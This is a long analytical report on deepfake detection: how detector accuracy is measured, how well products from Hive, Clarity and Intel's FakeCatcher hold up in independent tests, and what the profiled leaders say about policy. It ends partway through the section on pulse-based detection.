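# Kevin Guo, Michael Matias, Ilke Demir and Rijul Gupta: four leaders in deepfake detection and their policy positions

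## What a deepfake detector does and how its accuracy is measured

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that AI has made or altered so that it can pass as a genuine recording. Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate executives on video calls, propagandists to invent statements by politicians, and others to put real people into sexual images without their consent. An AI model that produces deepfakes is called a generator. A detector is software that estimates how likely a file is to be synthetic or altered.

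The four people in this report have built or sold deepfake detectors and have argued in public about what governments and platforms should do. Kevin Guo co-founded Hive, which sells content-moderation and detection models, and has been its chief executive. Michael Matias co-founded Clarity, a start-up that screens video and audio for deepfakes, and has been its chief executive. Rijul Gupta founded the detection company Deep Media and has been its chief executive. Ilke Demir designed the detector FakeCatcher at Intel, which she has since left. Her speaker biography in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Can You Still Trust the Eye in the Sky?* lists her as founder and chief executive of Cauth AI.

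Vendors tend to summarize a detector's performance with one accuracy figure. That figure means little without knowing the score at which the detector flags a file as fake, what share of the test files were fake, and whether the training data included fakes from the same generators as the test.

### From file to score

Most detectors are machine-learning models. Developers train a model on many files that they know to be genuine or fake, adjusting it until its outputs separate the two groups. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the signs these models use to detect fakes: inconsistencies in a face or voice, traces of the generation process, and abnormal colours.

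An image detector takes in a grid of pixels, usually shrunk to a fixed size. A video detector usually takes in only a sample of frames. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) includes the start-up BitMind's description of how its own commercial system handles video. The system picks about 16 frames, groups them into short chunks, computes a probability for each chunk, and combines the results, giving more weight to the confident ones. A brief fake passage can fall between the sampled frames, so the system also has a slower mode that covers the whole clip. BitMind's image detector is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of four networks into one verdict. If a quirk of one generator misleads one network, averaging in the other three is meant to correct the error. Audio detectors work on short stretches of sound, and some accept no more than four seconds at a time.

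A detector outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means "70% likely to be fake" only if 70% of the files with that score are fake. BitMind does not correct its scores to make them match actual frequencies, and Miyachi and Uys found that the match got much worse on heavily compressed or altered files. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) illustrates a related problem for newsrooms with a photo that a tool rates 70% human and 30% artificial. A reporter learns almost nothing from that rating about which part of the picture changed or whether the change matters.

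Someone has to choose the score above which a detector marks a file as fake, and the common default for this threshold is 0.5. Some genuine files, such as a badly lit webcam clip, score higher than some fakes, so no threshold can eliminate both false positives (genuine files marked as fake) and false negatives (fakes marked as genuine). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through, and lowering it does the opposite.

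Researchers therefore often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A detector with a respectable AUC can still be hard to use. BitMind's video model had an AUC of 0.82 on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, but with the threshold set so that it flagged only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

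False positives also do harm beyond the mislabeled file. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which works because people know that fakes exist. A politician caught on tape can call the recording fake without using a detector, but a false positive gives the politician a result to cite as evidence.

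### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a platform runs 10,000 videos through a detector and 1% of them are fake. The detector correctly classifies 96% of the fakes and 96% of the genuine videos (Intel has advertised 96% accuracy for FakeCatcher). It catches 96 of the 100 fakes but also flags 4% of the 9,900 genuine videos, which is 396. About 20% of its 492 alarms are therefore correct.

The share of fakes among the files is the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of fakes caught and *f* for the share of genuine files flagged. Then

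share of alarms that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Only *b* changes in the table below; the detector stays the same.

| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | about 400 | about 2% |
| 100 (1%) | 96 | 396 | about 20% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |

A detector with these error rates could help an investigator who submits only clips that already look suspicious. Without a second check, it would be close to useless for scanning every upload to a large platform. Deep Media has advertised 99% accuracy, but even a detector that reached 99% on both real and fake videos would be wrong in half of its alarms when 1% of the videos are fake. At that base rate, our 96% detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 4% to about 0.11%, or roughly one genuine video in 930, for nine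 in ten alarms to be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, also depends on the base rate. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images, 79 of them fake. A program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate on that set.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Generalisation is how well a detector performs on generators and recording conditions absent from its training data, and it is the technology's weak point. Different types of generator leave different statistical traces, and a model trained on one set of traces may miss fakes that carry another. The model may also have learned an incidental difference between the genuine and fake files in its dataset, such as how they were compressed. A detector with either flaw still scores highly if the test files come from the same source as the training files.

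Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested well-known open-source detectors on possible fakes that people had flagged during 2024, either on social media or by submitting them to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Their dataset, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, drawn from 88 websites and 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the material by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation. The detectors' average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets their developers had originally used. The AUC of one audio detector, AASIST, fell from about 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

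Retraining recovered much of the loss in video and audio. After further training on 60% of the new material, the video detector GenConViT reached 75% accuracy on the remainder, close to the 78% of the best commercial video model in the study. Chandra and colleagues infer that better training data may be the main reason for commercial vendors' lead. Some weaknesses remained after retraining. For example, background music, which is easy to add, still raised the share of missed audio fakes by 26%.

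*The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026) pairs more than 50 hours of genuine talking-head footage with a similar amount of fakes made with 14 video engines and three voice-cloning engines. Leading detectors still failed to generalise to it without retraining.

### Independent tests, and who was in them

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* also covered 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Hive. The best commercial model reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because when sources could not settle whether a clip was fake, the labellers called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Contracts obliged Chandra and colleagues to hide which supplier each result belonged to, so Hive's scores are unknown, but none of the 22 models reached 90%.

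Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS have built a different kind of benchmark, which collects a few samples from each of as many generators as possible. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with 250 images from each of 43 image generators and 10,000 clips from 40 voice-generation methods, plus three distorted copies of each clip. That version also includes images altered to evade detectors. A journal version of the paper, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, followed in March 2026. The main text of the 2025 paper ranks no products, and both papers advise buyers against judging commercial detectors by this dataset, because nothing can stop vendors from training on public files. The benchmark therefore offers no evidence on the four leaders' tools.

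Other tests do name Hive, and the results vary widely. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which Hive scored 98% on 630 artworks and 100% on 200 images. Scores were much lower on harder material. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used political images and videos that had circulated on social media. Deshmukh and colleagues hand-picked difficult cases, such as selfies in which only the face is synthetic, and most of their images were tiny. For its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, mixed genuine English speech and cloned voices in equal parts and kept the answers private.

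| Test of Hive | Material | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Genuine files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 232 political images | 83.6% | 0.94 | 18.5% | not reported |
| Lin and colleagues | 173 political videos | 44.5% | 0.78 | 66.0% | not reported |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 100 hard images | 45% | 0.90 | 70% | 0% |
| Podonos | 4,524 audio clips | 83.5% | not reported | 30.5% | 2.4% |

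Hive's 66% must refer to fakes that it marked as genuine. Lin and colleagues write in one place that the figure shows Hive marking genuine videos as fake, but their own table rules this out, because a model that called everything fake scored zero on the same measure.

The table mostly shows that Hive was cautious about labeling files as fake. It missed many fakes but seldom flagged genuine files in the tests that reported that error. Its AUC of 0.90 in the hard-image test means that its scores usually ranked fakes above genuine pictures, so a threshold below the testers' 0.5 would have caught more than 30% of the fakes. Lin and colleagues also applied a 0.5 threshold to Hive's video scores, and a customer who tuned it might get better results. However, tuning requires files that the customer already knows to be genuine or fake, and few customers have them. Reality Defender, a competitor,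 showed the opposite pattern in the Podonos test, where it missed 3.6% of the fakes and flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips.

Hive's audio result looks weak by current standards. In the Podonos ranking released on 29 October 2026, 13 of 28 systems had at least 95% accuracy, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a report by the vendor that now leads the ranking. Hive's figure was the same as in June, so it may describe an older model.

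None of these tests included a tool from Clarity, Deep Media or Cauth AI. Deshmukh and colleagues mention FakeCatcher only as a detector they did not evaluate.

### The policy instruments

A labelling duty requires whoever makes or publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one. The main example is Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty to disclose deepfakes had no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Deepfakes from before August do not need to be labelled retroactively.

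The same article requires providers of generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Providers can mark output with a watermark, a signal placed in the media itself, often invisibly, to show its origin, or with provenance, a record of the file's origin and edits that is attached to the file. The main technical standard for provenance, C2PA, binds a cryptographically signed record to the file. Both methods depend on cooperation, and a generator whose operator declines to take part produces unmarked fakes. Detectors are meant for the files that these methods miss. Lin and colleagues warn that viewers may come to trust any media without a mark.

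The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The act covers both real photographs and AI-made images, so a platform can comply without deciding whether an image is a deepfake.

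A right over one's likeness would let a person act against an unauthorised digital copy of their face or voice, whether or not it is sexual. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create this right across the United States. Tennessee law has protected voices against AI imitation since July 2024.

Government agencies can buy detectors through ordinary contracts, without a new statute. Some detectors already developed with government money perform poorly on current material. Lin and colleagues tested three from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and none exceeded 23% accuracy on the political images, where answering "fake" every time would have scored 86%. The developers had built them for older kinds of generator, and the programme has ended. Lin and colleagues suspect that nobody has updated the detectors since, which is a reason for contracts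 to cover maintenance as well as delivery.

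## Kevin Guo of Hive and Michael Matias of Clarity: detectors retrained as generators change

Guo and Matias both describe their work in computer security terms. Guo (2025) offered Hive's detectors as protection against the misuse of AI in *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content*, a presentation to a California regulator. In a February 2024 interview with IT Brew, *CEO of deepfake detector startup talks AI and disinformation*, Matias called deepfakes a kind of virus, with prominent strains that "fork and replicate pretty quickly."

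When a new generator appears, Hive and Clarity retrain their detection models with its output included. Antivirus companies do something similar when they collect samples of malicious programs, work out how to recognise them and send customers an update.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

The method depends on each generator leaving distinctive traces. Guo has said that every image from a given generator contains a pattern that a trained model can detect but people cannot see, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. Because the patterns differ, a detector can also estimate which generator made a file, a task called attribution. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) report in *Organic or Diffused*, a University of Chicago study, that Hive's detector could identify nine generators when they first tested it and 27 by April 2024.

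Clarity uses an ensemble of dozens of small networks. Matias told IT Brew that some examine the lips, nose, ears or eyes, some look for anomalies in the voice, and others reverse-engineer how a deepfake was made. According to ISRAEL21c's *AI startup fights the dangerous scourge of deepfakes on the web*, Clarity creates a separate model for each deepfake it finds, and Matias said that adjusting small models is much faster than retraining one enormous one. He did not explain in either interview how Clarity combines the networks' outputs. If one suspicious result is enough to trigger an alert, each added network brings more false positives. If most of the networks must agree, the others may outvote the only one that recognises a new kind of fake.

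No company can train a detector on a generator's output until it has samples, so detectors lag behind each new generator. Adobe's Firefly was the newest major generator in the Chicago tests, and it produced 6 of the 11 AI images that Hive mistook for human work. Ha and colleagues suspect that Hive had too few Firefly images to train on. The lag could be much longer for a generator that few people use, since Hive promises in *AI solutions for U.S. Government Agencies* to keep its models up to date with the most prevalent generators. A hostile intelligence service could build its own generator and never release it, in which case Hive might have no samples at all.

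Retraining on the right generator may not be enough either. Ha and colleagues trained DE-FAKE, a research detector, on images that Stable Diffusion XL had made from captions of everyday photographs. It was 92% accurate on other images of that kind but only 50% accurate on art from the same generator. The antivirus comparison fails here because a traditional virus signature is a piece of code that a file either contains or does not, while a generator's traces are statistical tendencies that vary with the subject of the picture.

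Later processing can also weaken the traces. Hive caught 97% of the AI images in their original form and 92% after heavy JPEG compression, the kind of shrinking that many websites apply to uploads. Deliberate alteration lowered detection more, to 68% for one type.

### Hive's moderation business and the defence contract

Hive has sold content moderation since 2017. Its models check billions of items a month for explicit or harmful material, including child sexual abuse images, and Hive names Reddit, Bluesky and Truth Social among its customers. Detecting AI images was a natural extension because moderation also uses classifiers to score each upload. A platform that already sends its files to Hive can request an AI-detection score too. Hive also counts Midjourney and Runway, which make generators, among its customers, and sells its own generative models.

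Hive uses "deepfake" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a real picture or video in which someone has swapped a face. It has separate models for face swaps and for media made entirely by AI, so a buyer needs to know which model a published accuracy figure describes.

In June 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, was looking for deepfake detectors it could buy quickly, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake detection technology* (2024). The unit announced a two-year contract with Hive on 5 December 2024. Biometric Update puts the value at $2.4 million and the number of firms considered at 36, which matches the 35 competitors in Guo's slides. MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech* gives the same value. MeriTalk and Smith (2024), in *DOD Selects Hive to Prototype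 Deepfake Detection, Attribution Tech*, both confuse Guo's Hive, which is in San Francisco, with a London company of the same name that makes smart-home devices.

Hive (2024) announced that it had provided five models:

- one for images and videos that AI made from scratch
- one for AI-made audio
- one for face swaps in images
- one for face swaps in video
- a "liveness" model, which judges whether a face belongs to the scene itself or appears on a screen or painting within it.

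The models run offline on the department's own machines, so analysts can check sensitive files without sending them to Hive. But when Hive retrains its cloud version, an offline copy does not improve until someone installs the new model. Hive's announcement includes no update schedule or error rates.

The unit called the project a prototype, and Hive called the contract "initial", which allowed for more work. The two-year contract ends in December 2026. Neither side appears to have announced a renewal or follow-on contract by early that month, although defence agencies can extend work without publicity.

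### The University of Chicago study

Guo's slides and Hive's sales page for government agencies both accurately quote Ha and colleagues as concluding that "Hive is the clear winner," but the study was about art. Ha and colleagues say that, unlike most earlier work, their study was not about telling deepfakes from real photographs. It also did not test detection of fake video, fake audio or face swaps, which is much of what the Pentagon bought.

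The team collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including anime and watercolour. To get comparable AI images, they used a captioning model to describe some of these works and gave the descriptions to five generators, which produced 350 images. They ran five automated detectors on the collection. They also recruited members of the public, professional artists, and expert artists experienced in spotting AI images. Each person judged 20 images, and "not sure" answers did not count.

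The table also includes a second test, in which the team altered 100 AI images and 100 human works in a way that can mislead classifiers. For the combined rows, the team used Hive's answer or the expert's, whichever was more confident.

| Judge | Images | Accuracy | AI images missed | Human art flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | unaltered | 98.0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 13 expert artists | unaltered | 83.0% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
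| 3,803 professional artists | unaltered | 75.3% | 25.4% | 23.5% |
| 177 members of the public | unaltered | 59.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Hive with an expert | unaltered | 92.2% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Hive | altered | 87.1% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| Expert artists | altered | 84.9% | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Hive with an expert | altered | 92.5% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

Hive beat the experts comfortably on unaltered images. The experts' main error was taking ordinary human mistakes, such as a window latch that did not line up with its shadow, as signs of AI. On altered images, the experts missed far fewer fakes than Hive did.

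Hive's zero false positives are impressive but come from a small sample. Ha and colleagues report 280 human works in this test, but their percentages match a total of 210, probably because they used the other 70 in a separate test of AI upscaling. A detector that wrongly flagged one human work in 200 would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the 210. On a site that receives a million genuine images a day, the same detector would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them.

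Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at Chicago and one of the study's authors, gave Hive its favourite endorsement but also a warning about its product. He and his co-authors found that people can get around Hive by altering images, and they expect the weakness to persist. They recommend combining the software with human experts. The table supports this for altered images, where the combination did better than either alone. On unaltered images, however, adding an expert lowered Hive's accuracy by six points and introduced false positives. The combination is therefore better suited to an investigator who has reason to suspect tampering than to a platform sorting routine uploads.

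The study also contains some evidence that updates help. After the paper was accepted, the team tried a simple evasion trick posted online. Hive resisted it better in June 2024 than in April, though a few slightly altered images still fooled it. Ha and colleagues could not tell whether Hive had trained on such images or changed the detector in some other way.

### Guo's case to California's election regulator

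Guo gave his April 2025 presentation to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces California's campaign-finance and lobbying rules. In his slides, he argued that people could once spot AI images easily but no longer can, and that society needs new tools to detect them. As proof that such tools exist, he cited the Chicago study and the defence contract. The Chicago study, which covered art, is less relevant to a regulator of political campaigns than the tests by Lin and colleagues on political media, where Hive missed most of the fake videos.

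One slide names two bills then before Congress, the NO FAKES Act on likeness rights and the Take It Down Act on the removal of intimate images. The slides take no position on either bill and do not address whether the state should require campaigns to label AI-made advertisements. The only policy they clearly support is wider use of detectors, which Hive sells.

### Clarity: from war footage to job interviews

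Matias founded Clarity at the end of 2022 with Natalie Fridman, who became its technology chief, and Gil Avriel, its operations chief. He had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and was studying computer science at Stanford. He told ISRAEL21c that he had asked companies, governments and universities how they planned to deal with deepfakes, and found them much slower than the people making the fakes. Clarity had about 15 employees in February 2024, when it announced a $16 million seed round. Bessemer Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst led the round, according to Biometric Update's *VCs like Clarity’s approach to deepfake detection, but there are alternatives*.

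Clarity's first big test was the Israel-Hamas war. Matias has said that the company worked with Israel's defence ministry to check incoming footage of the 7 October 2023 attack, and later examined hostage videos and other war material for intelligence agencies and publishers. It also gave journalists free access. These are his own accounts, and he gave no figures with them on how often the software was right.

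Much wartime disinformation would also get past a deepfake detector. ISRAEL21c recounts that CBS News reviewed about a thousand videos said to be from Israel or Gaza and found only 10% to be genuine. The rest included deepfakes and real footage from older conflicts in Syria and Iraq. Even a perfect detector would pass the older footage because AI hadn't altered it, so an editor would still need to find out where and when it was filmed.

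By early 2024 Clarity was also selling software that joins Zoom, Teams and Google Meet calls and warns participants when another person's face or voice seems suspicious. Companies could use the same technology in job interviews, where some applicants now use false faces. CTech quotes Matias describing an engineering candidate whom Clarity's systems identified as malicious in the final stages of hiring, shortly before he would have gained access to sensitive systems.

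Deel, a payroll and human-resources company that already used Clarity's software internally, bought the firm in August 2026. Deel did not disclose the terms, but the price was reportedly $45 million to $50 million (Constantin, 2026, *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows*). Clarity's team joined Deel (Tarre, 2026, *Deel acquires Clarity to expand AI-driven identity checks*). Deel's co-founder explained the purchase by pointing to North Korean hackers who pose as remote workers. Bouaziz (2026), in *Deel acquires Clarity*, also cites a forecast that a quarter of candidate profiles worldwide will be fraudulent by 2028.

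Deel plans to use Clarity's technology from recruitment to managing employees' devices and access. In October 2026, Matias argued in Disrupts' *Deel and Clarity on hiring fraud in the age of deepfakes* that a single identity check at hiring is no longer enough. Repeated checks could catch an impostor who passed the first one, but they also produce more false positives. Software that wrongly flagged honest employees in 1% of checks would raise an average of two false alarms a year for someone checked 200 times.

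### Matias on algorithms, public doubt and government

At a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv, Matias played one real clip and one deepfake and asked the audience which was which. Most did poorly. He then said that the most advanced detection tools had classified both clips as real, and concluded that "the algorithms aren't good enough." CTech's *The threat of AI-generated deepfakes is growing* summarises him as saying that nobody can rely on algorithms to detect deepfake videos.

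This was an odd thing for the head of a detection company to say, since Clarity's product consists of algorithms. One pair of clips is also weak evidence about detectors in general. Matias proposed a "firewall" that would spot a fake participant during a call, before the fraud succeeds. Speed does help in cases like one he cited, in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call on which all the senior executives were deepfakes. A result the next day would have been useless. But a firewall built from the same kind of classifier makes the same kind of errors, and it has to work from a compressed live stream with little time for a second check.

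Clarity's later work fits the remark better. An employer can compare a suspicious face with identity documents and with the person's behaviour after joining, so it does not have to rely on the video alone. Salivio (2026), in *Deel launches security tool to spot fake remote hires*, describes a Deel product from November 2026 that looks for forged documents, stolen identities and AI-generated personas. None of the independent tests covered earlier included Clarity, so outsiders cannot tell how much the media detector contributes.

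Matias worries that deepfakes will cause disbelief as much as deception. In Avisar's *Michael Matias*, an interview from the early weeks of the war, he warned of "mass skepticism" about information of every kind, but also predicted that the truth would prevail. At the 2024 conference he said that mistaking something real for a fake is even worse than missing a fake. A detector with many false positives would add to that skepticism.

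Matias told ISRAEL21c that he imagines authentic and deepfake footage existing side by side, with "transparency reports" to tell viewers which is which, a position closer to labelling than to prohibition. He also told Avisar that every major platform would soon need a verification system that works like a water filter, and said Clarity was preparing to supply one. He acknowledged that running such models on billions of files would be difficult. Clarity could also watermark media as fake or genuine, so it stood to gain from either approach.

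Matias expects laws to matter more over time, though he finds legislators slow. He told Avisar that another country had outlawed making and sharing deepfakes almost every week for the previous six months. That would be roughly 25 national bans, but in the interview he did not name any, say which he supported, or describe what a good law would contain. He was more specific about security agencies. He wants them to use detection to check intelligence material before they act on it. In that role the government is a customer, as it is for Guo.

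## Ilke Demir and FakeCatcher: detecting blood flow in video

Ilke Demir started from genuine video, whereas Hive and Clarity train their detectors to recognise the traces that generators leave in fakes. In a 2023 BBC news report, *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*, she said her team first asked, "What is real about authentic videos?"

Demir looked for signs of blood flow in the face. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood there, which slightly changes the colour of the skin. People cannot see the change, but software can measure it in ordinary video using a technique called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Medical researchers developed it to monitor patients without touching them.

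Demir worked on the idea with Umur Ciftci and Lijun Yin of Binghamton University in New York. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) compare the pulse to the special mark on a genuine banknote, because it appears in every real video of a face and generators cannot reproduce it. If they are right, a detector that looks for the pulse should, unlike Hive's and Clarity's, work on videos from any generator, including one that nobody has collected samples from.

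### From a face to a verdict

An rPPG signal is noisy because lighting, head movement and compression also change the colour of skin on screen. FakeCatcher therefore checks whether colour changes in different parts of the face happen together, and steadily over time, as they should when one heart supplies the whole face. This check does not require an exact heart rate.

The final version works in seven steps:

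1. Software finds the face and cuts the video into segments of 128 frames, about four seconds at 30 frames a second.
2. It maps the middle region of the face onto a rectangle, so that each patch of skin keeps its place when the head turns, and divides the rectangle into 32 equal parts.
3. It extracts a blood-flow signal from the colour changes in each part over the 128 frames.
4. It computes each signal's frequency spectrum, which gives the strength of its slow and fast variations.
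5. It stacks the 32 signals and 32 spectra into a grid of 64 by 128 numbers, which a computer can treat as a small grey image.
6. A small neural network, with three layers that look for local patterns, estimates how likely the segment is to be fake.
7. The software combines the segments' probabilities into one verdict on the video.

The team developed this design in stages, using two sets of videos. One was Face Forensics, a dataset that pairs real videos with fakes of the same footage. The other was their own collection of 142 videos from news articles, research presentations and other online sources.

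| Stage | Face Forensics | Authors' collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the genuine video from a pair | 99.39% | 83.55% |
| First general classifier, single segments | 75% | 76.78% |
| First general classifier, whole videos | 82.55% | 80.35% |
| Neural network on signals alone, whole videos | 90.66% | 82.69% |
| Neural network on signals and spectra, whole videos | 96% | 91.07% |

The 99.39% figure comes from a much easier task than the other figures. The software received a genuine video and a fake version of it, and picked as genuine the one in which signals from different parts of the face agreed better. Guessing would score 50%. A journalist checking a suspicious clip rarely has the original, and would hardly need a detector if they did.

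Judging a video on its own was harder because no fixed level of agreement between the signals separated genuine videos from fake ones. The first general classifier used 126 measurements of the signals and classified about 75% of video segments correctly. Most of the later improvement came from measuring 32 small areas instead of three large ones, adding the spectra and pooling the segments.

The blood-flow maps seem to carry useful information. A small network trained on the maps was about 87% accurate, while the same network trained on ordinary pictures of the faces in the team's collection was 55% accurate, barely better than chance.

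### Where Intel's 96% comes from

Intel launched FakeCatcher in November 2022 as the world's first real-time deepfake detector, with "96% accuracy". Intel's announcement did not include the name of the test behind that number, but Demir, then at Intel, said in the Pondering AI podcast episode *Generative AI* that it was Face Forensics. The 96% figure is in the last row of the table.

Face Forensics was an easy test even in 2019. One generator, Face2Face, produced all the fakes in the dataset, and FakeCatcher had been trained on other fakes from the same generator. Ciftci and colleagues describe the dataset as clean and suited to initial experiments.

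They also trained and tested FakeCatcher on videos from different datasets. After training on Face Forensics, it correctly classified only 67.61% of their own collection, or 96 of the 142 videos. After training on FaceForensics++, a successor with fakes from four generators, it reached 84.51%. FakeCatcher therefore needs varied training data too, although its designers write that it does not depend on the generator.

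Unfamiliar generators reduced accuracy less when the footage was otherwise similar. The team left each of the four generators in FaceForensics++ out of training in turn and tested on its fakes. Accuracy was between 94% and 96% for three of them and 81% for NeuralTextures, which works differently from the others. The fall to 67.61% may therefore be due as much to the lighting, movement and compression of online video as to unfamiliar generators.

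The 91.07% accuracy is the better guide to how the detector performs on online video, but it comes from a small test. The team trained on 60% of their collection, and the score matches 51 correct classifications out of 56 videos. With so few videos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 96%.

### False alarms and the BBC test

Ciftci and colleagues noticed that their first general classifier marked genuine segments as fake more often than it marked fake segments as genuine. Camera movement, head movement and uneven light had corrupted the pulse signal that would have identified the genuine clips. They switched to the neural network partly to fix this, but the imbalance remained.

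| Test set | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face Forensics | 96% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | 94.65% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Celeb-DF (celebrity face swaps) | 91.50% | 0.6% | 23.6% |
| Authors' collection | 91.07% | 3.1% | 14.7% |

If 1% of the videos on a platform are fake, the error rates in the last row of the table imply that only about 6% of the videos FakeCatcher flags would be fake. Hive's errors in independent tests were mostly fakes it missed, rather than real videos it flagged.

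Poor picture quality makes the problem worse. The team blurred the Celeb-DF videos to test how well the signal held up. Light blurring barely affected accuracy, but the heaviest blurring lowered it from 91.5% to 65.4%. The error rates in the table imply that about 66% of those test videos were fake, so a program that labeled every video fake would have been about as accurate.

Intel's product could analyse up to 72 video streams at once on its server processors. Intel advertised results in milliseconds, but that can only be the computing time, because the published method needs about four seconds of footage to fill its first map. Intel suggested that social media platforms could use FakeCatcher to block harmful uploads, and news organisations to avoid spreading manipulated video.

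By 2023 the system also analysed eye movements. Demir told the BBC that a real person's eyes converge on a point, while a deepfake's diverge like "googly eyes". She wanted users to see a separate percentage for each signal, such as heart rate, gaze and motion, so they could judge the reasons for a verdict. Intel does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for the combined system.

The BBC's reporters tried FakeCatcher at Intel's offices on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Most of the fakes were real videos in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had altered the mouth and voice. FakeCatcher missed only one fake, but it also flagged several genuine clips. The BBC pointed out that blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video, and that the system did not analyze sound, even when the voice made it fairly obvious that a clip was real.

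The BBC did not publish exact counts, and a dozen clips are too few to establish an error rate. Still, the result resembles the pattern in the table.

Demir replied that declaring a video fake is different from warning that it may be fake. The BBC took her to mean that the system was deliberately cautious, and that flagging some real videos was better than missing fakes. Her paper makes a similar case for automatic monitoring, where people check each alarm, but adds that too many false positives could overwhelm them. This caution is harder to defend when results go straight to the public, because false positives increase the liar's dividend.

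Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he did not doubt Intel's figures but doubted "whether the stats are relevant to real world contexts". He and other researchers wanted an independent evaluation of the system, and he offered to do it. No such evaluation appears to have followed.

### Deepfakes that inherit a pulse

Demir expected the pulse to remain hard to fake. Developers train a generator by adjusting it to reduce a measured error, so they must be able to calculate how a small change in the picture changes that error. She told Pondering AI that they could not do this with FakeCatcher's way of extracting the pulse, because it is not differentiable. Developers could train a substitute that imitates it, but they would need a huge set of videos with measured pulses, and none existed. Even then, she said, FakeCatcher could sample random places on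 the face, so a generator would have to get the pulse right everywhere. She thought gaze was much easier to fake, and believed that a company had already done it for video calls.

The 2019 paper proposes a "BioGAN", a generator trained to preserve biological signals, and acknowledges that building one would put "an expiration date" on FakeCatcher.

Many deepfakes start from a driving video, real footage of one person that supplies the head movements and expressions for another person's face. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin report that the pulse of the person in the driving video can also pass into the deepfake, so a generator may not need to learn to produce one.

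They filmed twelve people under even studio lighting and recorded electrocardiograms for some of them, to check that their software read heart rates correctly from video. They made 858 face swaps with their own method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program for swapping faces in real time. The software's readings from the genuine videos differed from the measured heart rates by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. Its readings from the fakes differed from the driver's measured rate by an average of 1.85 beats a minute for the team's own method and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive.

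The inherited pulse was weaker than the original. It was much less consistent in the older fakes from FaceForensics++, where the correlation between the fake's heart rate and the driver's ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Earlier researchers may therefore have been right about the low-quality fakes they had but wrong to expect the same of later ones.

Seibold and colleagues showed that a fake can have a realistic overall heart rate, but they report no test of FakeCatcher or any other existing pulse-based detector. Some press coverage went beyond this evidence. Popular Science's *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable* reported that pulse-based detectors had classified the new fakes as real. FakeCatcher compares many parts of the face, and a fake with a realistic overall heart rate could still have the wrong pattern across them.

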